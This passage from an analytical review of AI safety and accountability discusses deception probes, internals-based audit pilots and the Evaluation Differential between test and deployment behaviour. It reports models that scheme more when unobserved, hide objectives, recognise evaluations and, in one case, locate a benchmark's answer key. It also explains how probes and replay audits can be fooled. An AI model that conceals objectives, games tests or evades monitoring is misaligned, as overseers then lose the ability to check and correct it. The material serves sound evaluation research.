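Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a mathematical result from the safety tradition to argue for wider participation. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had studied an agent that cares about several independent features of the world but gives an optimiser a goal covering only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser eventually makes things arbitrarily bad for the agent, because it sacrifices the omitted features to improve the others. The result also applies if each feature is something a different person cares about. Suppose managers score a clinic's booking software on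 waiting times in the north and east of a town but not the south. The software can keep improving its score by taking appointments from the south, leaving patients there worse off than before. Some participants pointed out that the conclusion may fail if the features are linked, for example if patients in the south and east share a clinic.

Two projects tried to involve more people in writing a model's rules. Google DeepMind researchers held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules, then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two models performed equally well, but the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a benchmark.

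Participants widely agreed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model using people's ratings of its outputs, is a limited way to align models with human interests. Many thought it came too late in development. Participants were less sure what the participation projects had achieved. Some questioned whether a process run by a leading developer could produce legitimate rules, and whether keeping only rules with broad support would favour majorities.

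In 2024, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, a group that included several safety researchers, drew on discussions from the previous year to write *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. It proposes studying how to get feedback from varied groups before release, how to protect whistleblowers and how to give public deliberation real power over AI. It leaves out proposals that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing the structure of companies. But addressing Lazar and Nelson's worry about power may require such changes.

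David Krueger, who co-wrote the agenda, uses the term differently in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Krueger is most concerned about human extinction, and uses social analysis to explain why technical work alone won't prevent it. A developer keeps the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the danger, so developers invest too little in safety. Better alignment can even make this worse, because nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but companies are tempted to release one that is useful and still untrustworthy. Even with perfect alignment, systems that obey their developers could concentrate power, and systems that obey their users could bring something close to anarchy. Krueger therefore wants more technical work that supports governance, and says that hardly anyone in the safety community understands the relevant expertise of AI ethics researchers.

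Other safety researchers agree that technical success isn't enough. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warns technical researchers that no field is certain to help humanity regardless of how others use its results. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, accuses AI companies of framing catastrophic risk mainly as a technical problem because that framing suits them. A commenter on Casper's post replied that many leading safety researchers reject the purely technical view, and that one prominent institute had moved from technical alignment to governance.

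These writers use the same label but ask different questions. Krueger takes for granted which outcome is worst and asks why society might fail to avoid it. Lazar and Nelson also ask who decides which outcomes count. A company that gave public focus groups a say in its chatbot's rules might partly satisfy Lazar and Nelson, but it would do little about the race that worries Krueger. The related term "sociotechnical alignment" also varies in meaning. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) applies it to institutions as well as AI systems, while other researchers use it mainly for making a model's behaviour socially desirable.

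### What this implies for research on models' internals

Suppose a company trains a linear probe on a chatbot's activations to detect harmful requests. Somebody must first define "harmful", which could mean illegal, dangerous or merely embarrassing to the company. Somebody must then label the examples, deciding, for instance, whether a question about organising an illegal strike belongs with questions about making explosives.

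Researchers often take such labels from earlier work. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology published between 2022 and 2025, and placed 32 in a group that treats alignment as a set of safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests. Papers in this group often took their standards from existing datasets without systematically checking whether standards developed for one population suited another. Dönmez and Falenska closely read only a selection of the 32, so that figure is not a count of papers with this fault.

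Across the whole collection, the most common label for what a paper was trying to align was "underspecified". Annotators assigned these labels from titles and abstracts, so some papers may give a clearer definition in the main text. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all 66 papers on values, morals and culture and still found many loose definitions. Some papers in the review represent "values" as directions in a model's activation space, but finding such a direction does not show whose values it represents.

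Somebody must also decide what score is good enough. Suppose that the probe gives an accurate probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *m* be the cost of missing a harmful request and *f* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking costs less on average than answering when (1 − *p*)*f* < *pm*, or

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

If missing a harmful request (*m*) is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one (*f*), the company should block any request with more than a 10% probability of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. A nurse who needs to ask about overdoses might accept a very different cut-off from a company that fears bad headlines, and the model's weights contain no correct values for *f* and *m*.

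Testing an explanation involves choosing which users to test it on. Curtis and colleagues want researchers to check whether an interpretability method helps users predict a model's behaviour, correct it or notice deception. They add that what users take from an explanation depends on their culture, goals and prior knowledge. A method that helps the model's engineers might therefore mislead a radiologist. Developers currently make many of these choices because they control access to the weights.

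### The case against widening "safety"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, also asked people to name their concerns precisely. An attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting feared that linking bioweapons protection to content moderation would turn safety into a partisan cause. Albergotti compares the proposal to making the American workplace safety regulator also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

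Nelson replied that academics and trust and safety teams had used the broad meaning of "safety" first, and that the British government had narrowed it. This rebuts the charge that the broad meaning is a recent invention, but not the practical objection, because a word that has long had a broad meaning can still be more useful with a narrow one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, who collaborates and whom governments consult, so a narrow boundary can shut out people who study bias or privacy. Researchers could use separate names for extinction and unfair loans within the wider field, but funders would still have to compare the two. Judging each effort on its merits, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, requires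 somebody to weigh the harms.

Some critics from the accountability side reject the shared label for the opposite reason. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) fears that campaigners who adopt it will end up administering audits and lose the chance to challenge surveillance or the weakening of workers' power. Chen draws on the history of American policing, where demands for safety from racist violence led to better-run police bureaucracies and larger prisons. The comparison illustrates how the aims of reform can narrow, but it can't show that AI policy will go the same way.

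Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that the loosely shared word "safety" lets communities cooperate without agreeing on its definition. But Wang also notes that a model could satisfy SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm, and still fail the Blueprint's standard for safe systems, or the reverse. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a model is "safe" unless the speaker names the harms. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* explicitly limits the word to technical means of preventing large-scale harm and acknowledges that other dangers, such as mass surveillance, need more than technical solutions.

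### Facts and authority

A stronger objection is that whether a model deceives its users does not depend on who asks. Suppose investigators define deception as telling users something the model internally represents as false, in order to change what those users do. Public consultation cannot change whether a model does this. People may reasonably dispute the definition, for example over whether flattery or leaving something out should count, but once they have agreed on one, they need evidence to determine whether a model's behavior fits it.

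The Rekognition dispute involved both kinds of question. Anyone with access to the service and the photos could measure how many false matches it made at each threshold. But neither Amazon's engineers nor the ACLU could measure which threshold the police should use, or whether they should use the service at all.

Kroll and colleagues argue that technical experts cannot replace experts in sociotechnical systems, because the causes and remedies of AI harm are social as well as technical. This is a good reason to consult more kinds of experts, but expertise doesn't give anyone, whether sociologist or engineer, the right to choose which risks patients should bear. A patients' group could fairly demand a say in how often a hospital's model may miss a faint effusion, but it would still need someone to measure how often the model misses one.

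## Accountability that draws on evidence from inside models

The third view is that regulators need evidence from inside models to hold developers to account, because some safety claims are worth little unless somebody outside the company can check them against the model's internals. A tester can count how often a hospital's model misses an effusion, since doctors already know the right answer for each test scan, but testing would miss the bad behavior of a model that behaves well only while somebody is testing it. Most of the people who argue for this view work on interpretability.

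### What interpretability could offer regulators

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) combines the views of 29 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Most of the review is about methods, but the last part matches possible tools to existing legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risk. Knowledge of a model's internals could help evaluators draw out dangerous capabilities or notice that a model is underperforming on purpose. The Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents. A monitor that reads activations might flag incidents as they happen, and investigators might later work out which features of the input caused an incident.

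European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions, and such an explanation could draw on what the model computed. Tools for examining a model's internals might also find and remove copyrighted works that it has memorised. Auditors who can search a network directly for bias or safety faults have a better chance of finding rare, serious errors than those who can only test its behaviour.

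These uses were still prospects. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability had produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice, and that its methods did not yet outperform those that ignore a model's internals. Governance frameworks rarely specified how anyone would use an understanding of those internals. Researchers did not agree on what would count as success, and they often studied models in isolation. That is a particular problem for a concept such as fairness, because the same data can support different conclusions under different definitions.

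The review also warns that companies may exaggerate results. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation by telling a British parliamentary committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim the review calls false.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference that April. It links accountability mainly to explainability, here meaning the tracing of a model's behaviour to features of its input, such as the part of a scan that raised the score. Explainability tools can help determine who is accountable for a failure, though the document warns that they are often unreliable. It says mechanistic interpretability can instead support safety cases, if the analysis is thorough enough.

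Song and colleagues also note that the danger from a worrying discovery depends partly on whether the company has a process for telling senior leaders about it. Kroll and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the Challenger disaster. The document leaves out policy research, so it doesn't cover who should be able to demand evidence from inside models or what should happen when that evidence is bad.

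### Why a clean test record cannot prove absence

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) turn these hopes into a specific proposal. They begin with two imaginary models. One conceals an objective in every test, and the other has no such objective. Both leave the same record, so an auditor who has only the record cannot tell which model produced it.

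Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more testing doesn't help:

odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If the first model conceals its objective perfectly, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change, however many tests the auditor runs.

The conclusion is weaker if concealment is imperfect. Suppose the model reveals its hidden objective in 1% of tests, independently each time. It would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds of a hidden objective to about a twentieth of their previous value. Behavioural evidence can therefore be strong evidence against clumsy concealment. It is much weaker against a model that recognises tests, because such a model's lapses would not be independent if whatever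 lets it recognise one test also lets it recognise the others.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for other claims, and they match types of claim to types of evidence:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internals evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified changes | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
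| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, although the paper elsewhere lists limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behaviour cannot establish. A model that underperforms on purpose would raise the same difficulty as one that hides an objective. Calling internal evidence "needed" also doesn't mean it is sufficient, and the paper says mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

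It does cite cases in which evidence from inside models added something. In one, researchers probed the activations of reasoning models and found that a signal they interpreted as the intention to refuse dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before any answer appeared. In another, teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's internals or training data.

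### The audit gap and what laws require

Assurance is *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproducibly check the safety claim under comparable conditions, or if the measurements do not support the claim. The claim may still be true even if the assurance is fragile.

The *audit gap* is the difference between the level of access that a law or code assumes when it accepts certain evidence and the level that independent verifiers can actually get. Seth and Sankarapu rank access in five steps, from outputs alone up to access under state authority. They then grade 21 "instruments" (laws, voluntary codes and companies' own frameworks). Green means that verifiers can already check the claims, amber means that special access arrangements could close the gap, and red means that verifiers lack the necessary access at scale.

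AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, comes closest to a green rating because it mostly tests specified properties such as robustness and bias. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gets a red rating. It requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The paper infers that the law presumes developers can establish, for example, that a model shows no early signs of escaping control.

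This inference is open to challenge because the duties the paper lists are to describe and to report, and neither requires proof that a hidden property is absent. The grading also departs from the paper's own definition. According to the paper, SB 53 accepts test results and documents, which outside evaluators can often obtain, so the gap between the two levels of access should be small. The paper bases the red grade on what it would take to prove claims that it reads into the law.

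Seth and Sankarapu concede that some of the gap is deliberate, because many instruments require a documented process when regulators know they cannot verify the outcome. But they argue that, for the most serious risks, the claims in the legal texts still go beyond what such a process can deliver.

They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text: Article 55 of the EU AI Act, SB 53, AI Verify and China's interim rules on generative AI. They relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the other 17, which include four of the seven cases used in the main argument. Their conclusion held when they changed the grades of five disputed instruments, but that test doesn't show whether they read the laws correctly. The survey is therefore weak support for the claim that governments around the world now demand proof of absence. The argument about the two models doesn't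 depend on the survey.

### The pilot, step by step

The proposed remedy is modest. Organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute already test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Seth and Sankarapu want them to add internals evidence to that work, and they specify a pilot in enough detail for two laboratories to run it:

1. **A decidable claim.** The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a given context. The verifier must be able to settle whether this is true on a set of test cases that the verifier controls. The paper's example is that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.
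2. **Three lines of evidence.** The developer supplies these alongside ordinary refusal rates. A linear probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help. A patching experiment finds components that make the model refuse less often when researchers disable them. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's signal, or the circuit, emerged during that training and not earlier.
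3. **Preset thresholds.** The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95. Disabling the components must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison must show an increase after safety training. The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums before the evaluation. The developer and verifier can agree on stricter ones but not looser ones.
4. **Reproduction in a secure enclave.** An enclave is protected hardware that lets someone run an analysis without seeing or copying what is inside. The verifier reruns the developer's published code there and logs any departure from it, while the weights and training data stay sealed.
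5. **A fixed compute budget.** Both sides agree on it in advance, for example one day on an H100, a common AI chip. This keeps the developer's costs from creeping up and stops the verifier from searching until something fails.
6. **Publication whatever the result.** The verifier reports whether it reproduced the evidence fully, partly or not at all.

A small drop in the refusal rate can meet the second threshold. If refusal rates vary between test sets with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, disabling the components has to lower the rate by only 3 points, say from 97% to 94%. Such a drop is evidence that the components contribute to refusals. But the model still refuses 94% of the time without them, so other parts of the model may produce most refusals.

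The example in the first step also fits poorly with the argument that led to it. "The model refuses these requests" is a claim about behaviour, and a verifier can test much of it by making the requests. Evidence from inside the model is supposedly needed for claims like "The model has no hidden objective", but nobody knows how to settle that claim on a set of test cases, and the pilot excludes claims that cannot be settled this way. A successful pilot would show that outsiders can reproduce evidence from inside a model, but not that such evidence can establish that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective.

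Part of the pilot is also not yet feasible for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models above 405 billion parameters remains an aspiration, because running them in current enclaves would be prohibitively expensive. Comparing a model before and after safety training also remains an aspiration, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold the earlier version. For now, a verifier would often have only two of the three lines of evidence.

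### Where the 0.95 threshold comes from

AUROC is the same score as the AUC in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper. For a deception probe, it is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Ten deceptive and ten honest responses make 100 pairs, and a probe that scores the deceptive response higher in 95 of them has an AUROC of 0.95. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank responses backwards.

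The threshold draws on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained their main probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as it processed simple factual statements under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading, and AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a cut-off meant to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

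Later work has been less favourable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the method at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words), although the original paper described a score averaged over each response. On one dataset, correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC range, because AUROC doesn't use a cut-off.

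In the same study, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model, for example, treated every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but when a user asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers used the Apollo method to train a new probe for each model. The median AUROC was 0.91 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.75 on the models trained to lie, well below the pilot's minimum. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

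Training may not be the whole cause, because the probe also did badly when the researchers produced the gender behaviour with instructions alone. This kind of lie may be harder for the probe to detect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail on unfamiliar types of lie, especially when the conversation contains no sign of the lie.

A probe can also clear the threshold and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. A verifier using the pilot's threshold would pass this probe, but a company that needed the 1% limit would miss about four in five cases. The pilot would be more informative if it also set a minimum catch rate at a stated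 false-alarm rate.

### Probes that detect the wrong thing

A probe may also detect something that merely tends to accompany deception. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests for this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. One separates truth from obedience. The model gets the question "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would score the false answer as more honest. The other two tests separate truth from what is likely to come next in the text and from what a character the model is playing believes. All eight earlier probes they evaluated failed at least one test.

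Ordinary training can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment on four models trained with automatically checked rewards. The probes' average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing, although the training had not targeted the probes.

None of this shows that the information is missing from the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that a probe trained on both obedient and deceptive contexts achieved perfect separation at a model's final layer, even when rewards had trained the model to answer falsely. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three of their tests. A probe's performance therefore depends heavily on its training examples. The pilot lets the developer supply the probe, while the verifier controls the test cases.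 Unless those cases separate deception from obedience and anything else the probe might be detecting, the verifier could accurately reproduce a misleading result.

Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, which might replace fragile assurance based on behaviour with fragile assurance based on internals. They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive, and that agreement between the three is more convincing than any one of them. This helps if the three lines can fail separately. But if a probe has learned to detect obedience, the comparison could appear to confirm it, because safety training teaches models to obey certain rules and might well strengthen a signal for obedience. Patching is the better check, because it tests whether a component changes what the model does.

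They also accept that the pilot might fail. If it does, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims, rather than adopt a weaker substitute. They say their minds would change substantially if, within two or three years, evaluators were routinely using behaviour alone to catch hidden objectives before release, or if evidence from inside models proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

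### Training a model to pass

Once a test affects a company's right to sell a model, the company has a reason to train the model to pass it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to have a clear signal for the probe, or a neat circuit for the patching experiment, even if neither made the model safer in use. They argue that three lines of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that the designers of any future standard should treat resistance to gaming as a main requirement.

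The pilot has few safeguards against this. The verifier reruns the developer's own code, which can catch an invented result but not a model that the developer has shaped to produce a good one. Faking the signal might not be difficult either. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried information about deception in the activations of language models of up to 14 billion parameters, so a developer could train one direction to look right while the model relied on others. A verifier could respond by training its own probes on examples the developer had never seen, but this might take more time inside the enclave than a small fixed budget allows.

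Other critics think evidence from inside models is unnecessary, because regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests and safety cases and could do the same for AI. The paper argues that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas advanced AI has no such limits. Some researchers would rather design safeguards that hold even if the model is hostile, an approach called AI control. The paper treats this approach as a complement to evidence from inside models, because such safeguards limit the danger only in a particular setup and do not establish what the model itself is like.

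### Building interpretability into the model

Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, which develops tools for explaining AI models. These include DL-Backtrace, which traces a network's output back through its layers, and xai_evals, which measures how good explanations are. Lexsi Labs could benefit if regulators began to ask for evidence from inside models. That is a reason to look closely at the thresholds, but it does not affect the logic of the argument about absence claims.

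An earlier, more ambitious paper from the same group, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), proposes that developers make models easier to inspect from the start instead of studying them afterwards. Developers would divide the model into modules, limit how many concepts each unit can represent, and add "audit hooks", which are permanent records that link each decision to the circuits behind it. Auditors, certifiers, insurers and large buyers could use those records, so the scheme would not depend on regulators alone. An insurer, for instance, might charge less to cover a model whose safety circuits had proved robust.

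The pilot could run on some existing models, but this scheme needs new ones. Sengupta and colleagues admit that their constraints may reduce capability somewhat, and they present no model built this way. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model gives auditors false confidence but fails under scrutiny.

One proposed audit checks that the circuits for detecting bias activate properly across demographic groups. A record of this check might help a bank defend itself to an auditor. It would help a rejected loan applicant only if the applicant, or someone acting on their behalf, could read it and someone at the bank then had to reconsider the decision.

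## Outside audits that put behaviour first

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) take a fourth view, that auditors should welcome evidence from inside a model but accountability should not rest on it. First, safety claims concern what a model does. If a developer says that a model rarely deceives users, neither the model's statements about itself nor its internal representations can settle whether that is true. Second, outside auditors can examine a model's activations only if the developer grants access, so an audit centred on internals would depend on the developer's cooperation, which they consider a poor basis for independent assessment.

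Seth and Sankarapu also think that a clean test record can mislead, so their pilot checks the model's internals. Vishwarupe and colleagues would instead compare how the model behaves in a setting that resembles a test with how it behaves in one that resembles ordinary use.

### The gap between tests and use

The Evaluation Differential (ED) is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under deployment-like conditions, meaning conditions like those of real use:

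ED = *T* − *D*

where *T* is the rate in test-like conditions and *D* is the rate in deployment-like ones. The auditor keeps the model, the tasks and the scoring rule the same, and changes only the surroundings, such as the standing instructions, the available tools or the formatting. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for skill at coding.

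A model can have a differential without recognising a test. The hospital's X-ray model would have one if it gave the same scan a different score just because the file carried a test collection's label. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare this with work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that work, sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question.

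Vishwarupe and colleagues use two imaginary models to prove that an averaged score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose an auditor runs half the trials in test-like conditions and half in deployment-like conditions, then reports only the overall average. The first model shows the behaviour in every test-like trial and in none of the others, so its average is 50% and its differential is 100 points. The second shows it half the time in both conditions, so its average is also 50%, but its differential is zero. Because the two averages are the same, the differential cannot be calculated from the average, however many trials the auditor runs.

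Most safety evaluations don't mix the two conditions like this, because they run only tests. Test scores would distinguish these two models (100% and 50%), but not the pair that Seth and Sankarapu imagined, which behave identically in tests. The auditor has to measure both conditions and report them separately.

The paper's numerical example shows how much this can matter. An evaluation finds that a model schemes, or secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, in 5% of tests. The developer claims that the rate in use is no higher than 10%. Suppose other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less when it seems to be in a test. Rearranging the formula gives

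*D* = *T* − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model passed the test by a wide margin, but the claim about its use is false. The claim fails whenever the differential is below 5 − 10 = −5 points, so it would have been false even with a much smaller differential.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised differential, divided by the typical spread of the scores, so that auditors can compare different behaviours. In this example it is about −0.6, which statisticians conventionally call a medium effect, even though the model schemes five times as often in use. They also recommend reporting the plain differential, which is the one a regulator would need here.

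### Which claims survive

A differential affects some safety claims more than others. Claims that a model *can* do something still hold, because the model has done it. The paper calls these claims ED-stable. Claims about how often a model does something become weaker (ED-degraded), although knowing the direction of the differential still bounds the rate on one side. Claims that a rate stays below a limit can be the opposite of the truth (ED-inverted), as in the scheming example. If nobody can estimate the differential, the claim is ED-undetermined.

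BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well models research difficult questions on the web. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the questions' unusual style, guessed which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it. The model can reach its score on BrowseComp, but that does not mean it would research an ordinary user's question equally well, because such a question has no answer key to find.

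### Four kinds of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort the evidence about a differential into four kinds. They put behaviour first and use the others to help explain it.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor looks for | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A different rate of the behaviour in test-like and deployment-like conditions | Ordinary paid access to the model, and enough queries | Does not identify the cause |
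| Stated recognition | Remarks by the model that it is in a test | Outputs, and the model's written reasoning if the developer shows it | Misses recognition that the model never states, and training can suppress the remarks |
| Internal recognition | Activations that represent a test setting | Cooperation from the developer, or special access | The method may be wrong, and the model's behaviour may not depend on what it finds |
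| Sensitivity to cues | Which details of the test change the behaviour when the auditor removes them | Ordinary paid access, and many repeated runs | Expensive, and can miss cues that work only in combination |

An outsider can therefore collect three of the four without seeing any weights or activations.

The paper's main evidence of internal recognition comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). This method uses two extra copies of a language model, one that turns an activation into a written explanation and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a good explanation preserves what was in the activation. The explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude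 takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. They showed such signs in under 1% of real conversations, which came from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. Vishwarupe and colleagues report these numbers correctly.

In the destructive-coding test, Claude never said it suspected a test, so an auditor who read only its words would have found no sign of suspicion. Developers know about this problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic, but adds that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware.

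### Why signs of recognition are incomplete evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the internal signs reveal something about how the model represents its situation. They object that Anthropic did not also measure how the model's behaviour changed between these tests and matching real use. A model may represent that it is being tested without behaving differently, just as an X-ray model may encode race without using it. They therefore rate the claim about coding ability as undetermined, and a claim that destructive actions stay below some limit as a candidate for inversion until someone compares the model's behaviour in both settings.

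Other research supports this caution. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that detecting a test, representing it internally and acting differently because of it can vary partly independently. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who directly altered models' awareness of tests and found that the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models.

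Anthropic's reported recognition rates are also hard to compare. Benchmark problems and everyday conversations involve different tasks, so part of the gap between 26% and 1% may come from the tasks rather than from anything artificial about the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a task makes a model suspicious wherever it appears, and users bring the model the same mix of tasks, the suspicion will also arise in real use, and the test could still be a fair guide to how the model behaves there.

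Developers still publish figures on models' recognition of tests without reporting how much that recognition changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, examines the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, reviewers using interpretability tools linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

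The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss. Training against scheming had reduced covert actions in tests, but it had also made the model more aware of its situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model recognising the test. A test with that reasoning suppressed still differs from ordinary work in many other ways, so the experiments don't measure behaviour in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude only that there is a risk of inversion.

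Evidence from inside a model can still help an auditor. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a hidden motivation into a model, and an auditor with access to the explanations uncovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without them.

Anthropic also warns that the explanations sometimes invent details, that the method takes too much compute to run on every part of a long transcript, and that researchers should corroborate its findings by other means.

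### The steps of a TRACE audit

TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, is the paper's procedure for turning this evidence into a verdict on a particular claim. It has five steps:

1. The auditor quotes the developer's claim word for word and makes it measurable. This means stating the behaviour, the scoring rule, any limit, the intended use and the version of the model.
2. The auditor builds the test-like and deployment-like conditions. Independent raters, who don't know which is which, try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the details that distinguish them. If the auditor cannot build a defensible version of real use, the differential is undetermined.
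3. The auditor gathers whatever evidence is available of the four kinds and picks out cues that might affect the model.
4. The auditor replays the tasks in deployment-like conditions on the same version of the model, and estimates the differential with a margin of uncertainty. The auditor then removes the suspected cues one at a time to find out which ones matter.
5. The auditor narrows the claim to what the evidence supports, and publishes the original and the narrower version side by side.

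Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published accounts of past incidents, using the figures that developers chose to release. They say the most urgent next step is a full audit of a new model with a developer's participation.

In the second step, the raters compare the deployment-like conditions only with the test-like ones, not with real use. A replay could therefore look quite different from the original test and still look artificial to the model.

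### When the model recognises the replay

TRACE can measure a differential only if the model treats the replay as real use, which is becoming harder to arrange. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

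The scheming example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that the model recognises a share *r* of the replays and behaves in those as it does in tests. The auditor would then measure

*r* × 5% + (1 − *r*) × 25%

If *r* were 96%, the result would be 5.8%. The auditor would estimate a differential of less than one point and approve the claim, although the true rate in use was 25%. The replay would give the wrong answer whenever the model recognised at least three quarters of the runs. Because a failed replay produces a favourable result, the auditor may have no sign that it failed.

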